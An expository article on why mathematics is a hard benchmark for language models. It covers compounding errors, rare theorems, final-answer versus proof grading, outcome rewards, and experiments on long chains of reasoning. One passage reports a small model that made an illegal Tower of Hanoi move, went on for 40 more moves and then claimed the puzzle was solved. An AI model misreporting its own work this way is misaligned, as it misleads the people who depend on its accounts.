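# Why mathematical reasoning is a hard benchmark for language models: long derivations, rare theorems and the checking of proofs

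## What the argument claims and how mathematics is tested

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Mathematics has been a popular source of such tasks since at least 2019, when Google DeepMind released a huge, automatically generated collection of school-level questions. Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, gives the usual reason, which is that mathematics demands precise step-by-step reasoning and evaluators can check it rigorously and automatically.

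Other researchers think mathematics is an unusually awkward test, partly because they disagree about the checking. Zheng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Augmented Complex Problem Solving with Large Language Models*, name three difficulties and add an observation about competitions. Put in order, these make an argument with four premises:

1. The steps of a mathematical solution depend on earlier steps, so one wrong step can ruin the whole.
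2. Many problems, above all at graduate and research level, call for theorems that appear only rarely in a model's training text.
3. Solutions are hard to verify. For a proof, only a human reader or a formal check can confirm that the result is correct.
4. A right final answer can therefore hide a flawed solution, and in competitions models do produce right answers with wrong solutions.

Conclusion: mathematics is a hard benchmark for language models.

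Error propagation is the spread of one wrong step to the later steps that rely on it. The long tail is the very large number of facts that each appear only a few times in the training text. Under premise 2, it includes most specialised theorems. A solution is sound if every step needed for the conclusion is justified. Otherwise it is flawed, even if its last line is correct.

The "therefore" in premise 4 covers two separate claims. The first is that evaluators often check only the answer, because reading a full solution takes a lot of work, and so they miss errors in the reasoning. The second is that models often make such errors, which is an empirical claim that could be true of one model and false of another. If a model's solutions were nearly always sound, an evaluator who checked only answers would miss very little.

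Zheng and colleagues find the same three difficulties in software engineering and data science. They rate many real-world problems as more challenging than mathematical questions with a definite answer, partly because the results are hard to check. The argument is therefore better read as a list of reasons why mathematics is hard than as evidence that it is harder than everything else.

### Hard for whom?

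The argument conflates two meanings of "hard benchmark." A benchmark can be hard to solve, meaning that the model seldom produces a correct solution, or hard to score, meaning that people and software struggle to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Dependent steps and rare theorems contribute to the first difficulty, and the effort of verification contributes to the second.

Finding an answer can be harder or easier than checking it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can check the result by multiplying. Zheng and colleagues point out that data science often works the other way. Analysts can apply many modelling techniques to the same dataset, and working out which is best may be the difficult part.

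If anything, difficulty in scoring makes a test easier to pass, because a marker who overlooks mistakes awards points for them. Premises 3 and 4 therefore give a reason to distrust high scores, but no direct reason to expect low ones.

The difficulty of evaluating mathematical reasoning can limit the models themselves through training. Developers improve models by scoring their attempts, so they have trouble training a skill that they cannot score easily. Zheng and colleagues argue that, in theorem proving, it is difficult to train models to reason rigorously without an effective way to verify proofs. How much weight this deserves depends on how models write and learn.

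### How a language model writes a solution

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, digits and symbols. Given a problem, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text, and runs the same computation on the slightly longer text. If $x$ is the problem and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the solution, the probability of the whole solution is

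$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

When a language model makes a slip in the second line of a derivation, the slip becomes part of its input for every later line. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, wrote that such models have no mechanism to correct their own errors, and that solutions which veer off course soon become unrecoverable. A model cannot delete a token, but it can write more tokens that identify the mistake and start again. The models of 2021 were poor at this.

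The usual training objective does not help much either. The first stage of training pushes a model to assign high probability to the token that came next in a large body of human text. Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that this favours local coherence over derivations that are valid as a whole. In their example, a word problem about two sisters planting flowers, the model sets up the right equation, solves it, and divides ten flowers between two daughters to get five each, but on the next line it gives 6 as its final answer.

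Writing out the working before the answer is called chain of thought. Early evidence on whether it helped was mixed. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model did far worse on school word problems when they trained it to give the answer with no intermediate steps. In the same year, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, found that models that wrote their own solutions to competition problems first were less accurate than models that answered at once. The likely explanation is that working helps only when it is good enough to build on.

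A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. This reasoning may run to many pages and include false starts, checks and changes of approach. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Developers produce such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and each attempt receives a numerical reward. Training then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded attempts more likely.

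Most often that number is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it for a problem $x$ and an answer $y$ as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\},$$

that is, 1 if a checking procedure accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. Outcome rewards are cheap wherever a checker exists, so developers can use them on an enormous scale. They carry very little information, though. A solution with two errors that happen to cancel earns 1, exactly as a sound solution does, while a solution with forty good steps and a slip at the end earns 0.

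The alternative is a process reward, which adds up a score for each intermediate step. This gives the training procedure information about where errors occurred, but a person or program has to score the steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, saw no simple way to automate the scoring, so they had people label about 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They needed no people for outcome labels, because software could compare the final answers.

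### Three ways of marking

Evaluators, like trainers, can mark only the number or expression at the end of a solution, as in a final-answer benchmark, or the whole written argument, as in a proof benchmark. The argument is normally an informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose for a reader to judge. Evaluators can also require a formal proof, written in a programming-like language so that software called a proof assistant can check every step. Lean is the proof assistant that researchers most often use with language models.

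A small task shows how much depends on the choice. Find the sum of the first $n$ odd numbers.

The sums of the first one, two and three odd numbers are $1$, $1+3=4$ and $1+3+5=9$. These are the squares of 1, 2 and 3, which suggests that the first $n$ odd numbers sum to $n^2$. The formula is right, and that is enough on a final-answer benchmark, where the marking software compares the expression with the stored answer and awards the point.

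Comparing final answers is easy but not trivial. Hendrycks and colleagues had models put the final answer in a marked box and follow formatting rules, so that a program could find it and test for an exact match. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released competitions, uses a program that converts each answer into a symbolic expression and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the stored one. By August 2026 the answers had become so complicated that this program failed too often. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a model judge, a language model that marks solutions, which here only had to compare two answers. The judge agreed with the true label for 99.65% of responses on earlier editions of their test, so this kind of marking is close to a solved problem.

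The marker has not seen any reason why the formula holds. Three cases do not establish a rule for all $n$, and sometimes the pattern breaks. For example, if every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest possible number of regions inside is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 for six. A solver who noticed the doubling after four points would answer "16" for five points and receive full marks on a final-answer benchmark, even though the rule fails for six points.

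An informal proof of the odd-number formula closes the gap by induction. For $n=1$ the sum is $1=1^2$. Suppose the first $k$ odd numbers add up to $k^2$. The next odd number is $2k+1$, and

$$k^2 + (2k+1) = (k+1)^2,$$

so the formula also holds for $k+1$. Since it holds for 1, it holds for 2, then for 3, and so on without end. A reader can check this in a minute. On a proof benchmark, the bare remark that the pattern continues would earn little or nothing.

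Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave reasoning models the problems from a proof competition and found that the models often asserted, without proof, that a pattern from small cases held in general. Such a guess can still lead to the right answer when a problem asks only for a number. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) argues that a numerical answer can hide errors in the reasoning, whereas one faulty inference can invalidate a proof. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), which graded olympiad solutions, likewise concluded that correct final answers are not an adequate measure of reasoning.

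Marking written solutions takes more expert labour than comparing expressions. Petrov and colleagues recruited four judges, all of whom had been on a national olympiad team or had reached the last stage of selection for one. The competition publishes no official marking scheme, so the team wrote one for each of the six problems. Two judges independently graded every solution out of seven points, giving partial credit for real progress. All of this work has to be repeated when new models appear.

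For a formal proof, someone first has to write the statement in code. In Lean the odd-number formula looks like this:

```
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2
```

In words, for every natural number $n$, the sum of $2i+1$ for $i$ from 0 to $n-1$ is $n^2$. The model must then supply a proof, also in code, and Lean accepts or rejects it without a human judging the steps. The drawback is that the model has to write in a demanding language. Petrov and colleagues consider the method too harsh on mostly correct reasoning, because a minor error can make an otherwise valid proof fail.

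So Skuse and Zheng and colleagues can both be right about verification. Software checks a final answer or a formal proof quickly and reliably, and the difficulty in premise 3 belongs mainly to informal proofs, which are what mathematicians mostly write. In *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) illustrate this by comparing a school competition, where almost every question has a numerical answer, with the Millennium Prize Problems, none of which has one.

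### The tests

Seven tests come up again and again in this debate:

- GSM8K: about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, which Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2021.
- MATH: 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, each with a single boxed answer, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination: 15 questions in three hours, each with a whole number as its answer, for students who did well in an earlier round.
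- USAMO, the USA Mathematical Olympiad: six proof problems over two days, for the best performers in the earlier rounds. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calls the AIME and the USAMO the premier high-school mathematics competitions in the United States.
- IMO, the International Mathematical Olympiad: six proof problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, for school students from more than 100 countries.
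- Putnam: a yearly competition for undergraduates in the United States, with twelve proof problems.
- FrontierMath: a private collection of more than 350 problems with known answers, from undergraduate to early postdoctoral level, which Epoch AI maintains.

GSM8K, MATH, the AIME and FrontierMath are final-answer benchmarks. The USAMO, the IMO and the Putnam are proof competitions, but scores on their problems don't always come from graders reading written proofs. PutnamBench, for example, contains Putnam problems translated into formal languages so that software can check the proofs. It helps to know how each score was marked before comparing it with another.

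A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Within about a year, models went from failing competition tests to nearly saturating them. No model that Petrov and colleagues tested scored above 30% on the 2025 USAMO, while GPT-5.5 reached 98% on the 2026 exam, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*.

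## Why one wrong step can spoil a long derivation

A wrong step can spoil a derivation even when every later step is correct, because the later steps build on it. Suppose a solver expands the left side of $3(x-4)=18$ as $3x-4$. The next two lines, $3x=22$ and $x=22/3$, each follow from the line above, but the correct answer is 10. Proofs go wrong in the same way when they rest on a false lemma, an intermediate result that the main argument uses. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that the rest of such a proof can be valid line by line while the proof as a whole is unsound, with no visible sign of the error.

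### A chain of equally reliable steps

Suppose a solution has $n$ steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. Suppose also that a mistake at one step has no bearing on the chance of a mistake at another, and that nobody corrects anything. The chance of getting the first two steps right is $p \times p$, and for the whole solution it is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n.$$

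To find how long a solution can get before the success rate drops to $s$, set $p^n = s$ and take logarithms. This gives $n \ln p = \ln s$, so the length is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p},$$

which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call the horizon length.

| Accuracy per step | All 50 steps right | All 500 steps right | Length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
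| 99% | 61% | 0.7% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% | about 6,931 steps |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the bound $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$ for the probability that all $n$ steps are correct, where $\varepsilon = 1-p$ is the error rate per step. Since $\varepsilon n$ is the expected number of errors, a solution with one expected error is error-free at most 37% of the time. Making errors ten times rarer allows a derivation to be about ten times longer with the same chance of being correct.

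Short problems show very little of this effect. Over eight steps, the most that a GSM8K problem needs, a model with 99% accuracy per step scores 92%, while one with 99.9% scores 99%. Over 500 steps, the same two models would score 0.7% and 61%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that improvements in step accuracy that look like diminishing returns on short tests can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

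### LeCun's argument

The best-known pessimistic use of the formula comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and concerns autoregressive models, which write token by token. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at MIT, LeCun (2023) let $e$ be the probability that any new token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and could not be fixed without a major redesign. In posts on the same argument, he granted that training can make $e$ smaller but held that it cannot eliminate the problem. He was still presenting the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

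The formula predicts a much lower chance of success if we count tokens instead of steps. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a fully correct text halves about every 70 tokens if the error rate per token, $e$, is 1%, and about every 700 if $e$ is 0.1%. A reasoning model may write many thousands of tokens on one problem and still get it right, so either $e$ is tiny or the formula does not describe these models.

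Miranda accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption."

The formula is only meaningful if $e$ is the chance of a mistake that the model never corrects. Hardly any token makes a correct answer impossible, because a model that has written $3x-4$ can write on the next line that the expansion was wrong. Whether a mistake is corrected depends on everything the model writes afterwards, so $e$ cannot be calculated from the error rate of single tokens.

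### Unequal and dependent steps

Dropping independence does not get rid of the product. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, use the chain rule of probability to write the chance of a perfect run as

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n,$$

where $p_k$ is the chance of getting step $k$ right given that every earlier step was right. This holds for any process at all. What goes is the single number $p$, and with it the guarantee of exponential decay. If the error rates run 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, they add up to 2%, and the chance of a perfect run stays near 98% however long the solution gets.

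The error rate could also rise during a derivation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models it as growing linearly with depth, on the grounds that a model keeps track of its own earlier results less well as the text gets longer. The paper's parameters imply a rise of 0.1 percentage points per step. At that pace, a model that starts with a 1% error rate would finish 50 steps without a mistake about 16% of the time, compared with 61% if the rate stayed at 1%.

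Sinha and colleagues found that some models make more mistakes after earlier mistakes. This does not lower the chance of a perfect run, because the effect begins only after the first mistake, but it does affect the model's ability to recover.

When problems differ in difficulty, raising the average step accuracy to the power $n$ underestimates the success rate, and the gap widens as derivations get longer. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its problems and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, so this formula predicts 0.7% success at 500 steps. The true figure is 50%, because the model solves all the easy problems and almost none of the others.

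A direct test found a gap of this kind in software work, though not in mathematics. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models jobs that required a series of linked requests to online services. They measured the pass rate on each subtask alone and multiplied the rates to predict success on chains. The prediction was almost exact for chains of two subtasks, but for chains of twenty it was 41.4%, while the models achieved 74.4%. This is strong evidence against predicting success by assuming that steps are independent, but it does not show that length is harmless, since the pass rate on single subtasks was 93%. The researchers suggest that the gap arose because a model that copes with the early parts of a job tends to cope with the later parts, and because the grading of chains did not check every intermediate result.

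Tokens differ in importance too. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, split a text of $n$ tokens into $k$ key tokens, which depend on distant context or outside knowledge, and the rest, which grammar and the surrounding words largely settle:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

One estimate puts the key tokens at 5% to 10% of the text. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, and the error rate is 1% on those and practically zero elsewhere, the whole text is correct about 40% of the time. With a 1% error rate on every token, it would be correct about 0.004% of the time.

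That is a big difference, but the decay is still exponential unless $k$ grows more slowly than $n$. Arbuzov and colleagues assume this slower growth but have not measured it, and they describe their work as a synthesis with no fitted curves. The 9% figure behind their estimate also comes from ordinary text, which probably has a lower share of key tokens than a derivation in which every sign and subscript counts.

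Their other argument is that errors on key tokens vary from one attempt to the next. As evidence, they cite earlier work that raised GSM8K accuracy by 17.9 points by sampling several solutions and taking the majority answer. This shows that separate attempts tend to fail in different ways, but not whether errors within a single attempt are independent, which $p^n$ requires. The argument also fails when a model lacks a fact, because every attempt then goes wrong in the same place. Still, variation between attempts is very useful for correcting errors.

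### What repair buys

Give the solver a checker that catches a share $c$ of the errors, and suppose the solver fixes every error the checker catches. The accuracy per step becomes

$$p_{\text{eff}} = 1-(1-p)(1-c).$$

If a model gets each step right with probability $p = 0.99$ and a checker catches a fraction $c = 0.9$ of its errors, the effective accuracy per step is $1 - 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.999$. The length at which a derivation has a 50% chance of being entirely correct then rises from 69 steps to 693.

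Models can do some of this checking in their own working. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant replied to LeCun that a model can write down a wrong estimate, notice the error and revise it, so the chance of a correct answer can rise as the text gets longer. Another pointed out that science and evolution are also long processes full of errors, which experiment and natural selection correct. Someone else defended LeCun, arguing that long outputs drift away from anything in the training text, and that people seldom publish their false starts, so a model sees few examples of recovery. That was a fair worry in 2023, but reinforcement learning on long workings has since given models a great deal of practice at recovering from errors.

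Miranda suggests describing such a process with two states, on track and off track. If a model on track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and a model off track recovers with probability $r$, the chance of being on track after $n$ steps is

$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n.$$

For $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$ this settles at 91%. Checking each step only once slows the decay, but a constant chance of recovering from an earlier error stops it. Long derivations probably fall between these two cases, because an old error gets harder to undo as more work rests on it.

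False alarms reduce the gain from checking. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so most of the steps that even a decent checker flags will be correct. Suppose 1,000 steps contain 10 errors, and the checker catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the correct steps, or about 50. If the solver reworks each flagged step and gets the same result for the correct ones, the false alarms only take time. If the solver instead accepts one false alarm in ten and replaces a correct step with a wrong one, that adds about five errors to the one the checker missed. The effective accuracy is then 99.4%, and the half-success length is about 116 steps, compared with 693 if no correct steps were spoiled. If about nine correct steps per thousand were spoiled, checking would gain nothing.

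Errors that every check misses limit how much repeated checking can improve accuracy. A second check would raise the model's accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% if it caught nine in ten of the errors that the first missed. But if the checker missed those errors because it cannot recognise them, running it again would not help. Language models seem to fail this way. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that ordinary model checkers accepted the same invalid proofs in trial after trial.

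The problem gets worse when one model both writes and checks a derivation. A checker might catch 90% of errors in general but only half of the errors made by a solver that reasons the same way. The effective accuracy per step is then 99.5%, and the chance of a fully correct derivation falls to half after 138 steps. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving research-level results, reports that a model tended to accept its own proof when it checked it in the same session. Checking in a separate call to the same model helped, but subtle flaws still got through, so the system moved to a more independent verification stage.

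When errors really are independent, repair can go a very long way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move and supplied the strategy and the current position. They then sampled answers until one had $k$ more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and a single rival takes the rest, the right answer wins with probability

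$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At $p = 0.99$, a lead of three votes reduces the per-step error rate to about one in a million. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and got every move right. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

Voting would have failed if the same errors had kept recurring across samples. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two runs never erred on the same move, but in the full run one move took 18 rounds of voting. The puzzle also suits voting better than proofs do. The researchers supplied the strategy, and software could immediately check whether two answers matched. Someone writing a proof has to find the strategy, and two correct next lines may look completely different.

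### A graph instead of a chain

The formula $p^n$ assumes that every step is necessary, which is true of few solutions. A solution is better represented as a graph, with a point for each step and an arrow from each step to the later steps that use it. A mistake can spoil only the steps that depend on it, directly or indirectly, so it puts the answer at risk only if the answer depends on it too.

Suppose a problem asks for the largest possible size of some arrangement. A solver finds an arrangement of size 12 in eight steps, then spends 22 more steps proving that 13 is impossible. If each step is 97% reliable and errors are independent, the eight steps that produce the answer are all correct with probability $0.97^8 \approx 78\%$, and all 30 steps of the proof are correct with probability $0.97^{30} \approx 40\%$. In the other 38% of cases where the answer is right, the proof contains an error.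 These cases make up almost half of all right answers, and a final-answer benchmark would give them full marks. The 78% is, if anything, too low, since a solver can also reach the right number by luck or through two errors that cancel.

Something similar probably explains part of the surprising result in APIFlow-Bench. Its chains have 20 subtasks, but the graders checked only the last one and the earlier ones it critically depended on. Independent errors would produce a 74% success rate if only about seven of the 20 subtasks mattered. Seven is only an illustration, because the success rate would also be higher if models that got one subtask right were more likely to get the others right.

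One contributor to the LessWrong discussion observed that longer documents tend to become more modular, with each section depending less on what came before. Mathematicians write this way when they break a proof into lemmas. This makes the proof much easier to repair, because a solver can replace one broken lemma and leave the others alone. But if the theorem uses every lemma, just as many steps have to be right in the end.

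### Slips, wrong plans and unjustified steps

So far a step has been either right or wrong. Three kinds of failure behave differently enough that one number $p$ cannot cover them.

A slip in execution is a mistake in carrying out a sound plan, like the bad expansion of $3(x-4)$. The formulas above fit slips best. Slips are local and often vary between attempts, and a fresh try or a numerical check will usually expose them.

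A solver can carry out every step correctly and still fail because its plan is wrong, for instance when it sets out to prove a false lemma. If $q$ is the chance of choosing a workable plan, the chance of success is closer to $q\,p^n$, which cannot exceed $q$ however much $p$ improves. Rechecking the lines or going back one step and continuing does not help. The solver has to recognise that the approach is wrong and drop it.

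Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together, mostly on research questions. In 35 runs, restoring the agent's state to the point just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. In 72% of the runs, the record already contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so we can't tell from it how often agents catch their own errors, and a language model classified the runs.

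Bad plans are common in proofs as well. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) classifies 44% of the errors in one model's proofs and 27% in another's as strategic, meaning that the model pursued the wrong objective or misread the problem. Unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims and miscalculations made up 28% of the first model's errors and 46% of the second's.

Unlike other errors, an unjustified step that happens to be true leads to nothing false. For example, if a solution assumes without proof that the sums of odd numbers will go on being squares, every later line that relies on this is correct, and so is the answer. Numerical checks will not find the gap, because the numbers agree. Per-step accuracy therefore has to be measured separately for truth and for justification. If a model's steps are true 99% of the time and justified 97% of the time, then about 74% of its 30-step solutions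 contain only true steps, and about 40% contain only justified ones.

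## What experiments show about errors in long chains of reasoning

Ordinary mathematics benchmarks give little information about compounding errors. A model that fails an olympiad problem may have made a calculation error, chosen a bad approach or not known a theorem it needed, and it gets the same score in each case. Researchers have therefore built tasks in which every step is easy and the chain can be any length.

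### A running sum

The cleanest of these tasks comes from a September 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they sent one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Since the dictionary and the words gave the model all the knowledge and planning it needed, it could only go wrong in carrying out the steps.

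All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A steady error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce that figure, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, which the formula $p^n$ does not allow for.

Accuracy might have fallen because the model's input was getting longer or because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to have a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were still almost perfect at turn 100, while smaller models had declined. Errors in the record lowered accuracy even in the largest models, and more errors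 lowered it further. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because a language model produces a likely continuation of its input, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

In a derivation, a wrong line already spoils the lines that depend on it. Self-conditioning would also make unrelated lines less reliable. Sinha and colleagues examined records of failed agent runs on three benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures fit this pattern, although they had to make that judgement by hand.

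Reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models that wrote out their working before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. This is only partly reassuring for mathematics, because the working from earlier turns was no longer in the input and the new working did not refer back to earlier answers. Ignoring past answers works when the whole list of words is still in the input and can be added up again. But line 40 of a proof may depend on line 12, and a mistake inside one long working stays in the model's input until the end.

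Telling models to recheck the previous total did not solve the problem. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled the space available for input sooner, and their accuracy then dropped sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck.

Sinha and colleagues also sent all the words at once and searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column of this table shows the constant-error formula applied to their results.

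| Model (tested 2025) | Longest list at 80% success | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 1 in 540 |

Models that had to answer with no working, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could not get past six words. A model could in principle add a list in parallel rather than in order, so the team repeated the test with products of $2 \times 2$ matrices, where that shortcut is much harder. Models could not reliably multiply even two matrices without working, but did far better when they could write out their working.

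### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Three months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, had drawn a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar test. The team, at Apple, used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. These were the Tower of Hanoi, swapping checkers along a line, restacking blocks, and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. A simulator checked every move, and each model got 25 attempts at each size.

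The reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of OpenAI's o3-mini) did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles and sometimes worse on small ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks, which take 255 moves. Near that point, the reasoning models also started to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Even putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not acquired problem-solving abilities that generalise.

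Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, in a comment largely written by the model Claude Opus, and made three main objections:

- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The Apple team had tested such cases and marked the models as failing.
- Writing out every move takes a lot of text, about ten tokens per move, and some models stated in their answers that they were stopping to avoid excessive length.
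- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admitted that the number of trials was too small for firm statistics.

The River Crossing objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version. They also dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They did not accept the objection about output length, and the evidence favours them. At ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and Claude and DeepSeek had a limit of 64,000. Lawsen had by then corrected an earlier estimate and accepted that solutions would only reach the limit at 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the size at which accuracy collapsed. The comment's fallback explanation, that models choose to stop early, does not account for illegal moves,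 the first of which typically came around move 40 on eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also supports Shojaee and colleagues, reporting a rerun in which Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 reached the limit of their ability at seven or eight disks, though no output was cut off.

Random token sampling does not explain the collapse either. When Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off, it collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

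A model that writes a correct program knows the method, but it may still be unable to carry it out by hand for 255 moves. Sinha and colleagues interpret the Apple results as showing that the models follow the right plan for many moves and then make a mistake in executing it. That fits the finding that giving the models the method does not help, since they already knew it.

A fixed error rate per move cannot fully explain these failures, however, because each move becomes less reliable in larger puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. If it solved 95% of those puzzles and its error rate per move stayed the same, it would solve about $0.95^{255/31} \approx 66\%$ of the eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves. It solved almost none. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

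In a million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment in November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues made a fresh call to the model for every move, and the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. The moves themselves therefore do not get harder, and errors in long solutions probably arise because the model has to keep track of the position through its own lengthening output. The team also found that answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around one in a thousand for shorter answers. The length may be a symptom of confusion, because a confused model tends to write more.

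In one example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model running without extended reasoning, attempted a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle that needs 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct, but move 23 illegally put disk 5 on a peg that already held the smaller disk 3. It then produced another 40 moves and ended at move 63 with the statement that all the disks had reached the final peg.

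### Drops that are too steep for a constant error rate

The calculation for Claude also works as a general test. Under the formula $p^n$, the success rate falls from 90% to 10% when a chain becomes about 22 times longer, since $\ln 0.1 / \ln 0.9 \approx 22$. If accuracy falls faster than this, either the error rate is rising or the longer problems are harder in some other way.

*The Deterministic Horizon* reports that accuracy falls faster with length than a constant error rate per operation would predict. Models had to find a series of operations that turns one arrangement of items into another. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 operations, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. If its error rate per operation had stayed constant, it would have solved 47% at 30 operations and 29% at 50. Across the twelve models tested, accuracy fell below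 50% at between 19 and 31 operations.

The paper attributes the extra decline to a rising error rate, which it says comes from weakening attention. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the measured change in attention accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the fitted error rate and the researchers did not measure the rest directly. Some of the decline may come from planning, since the model has to find the operations as well as apply them, and the search is harder in deeper puzzles. The practical result is clearer. Models that could hand the work to a program scored 76% to 94% on these puzzles, against 17% to 42% for models that wrote out their reasoning. The paper limits its claim to tasks that require tracking a single exact state, and excludes short arithmetic word problems.

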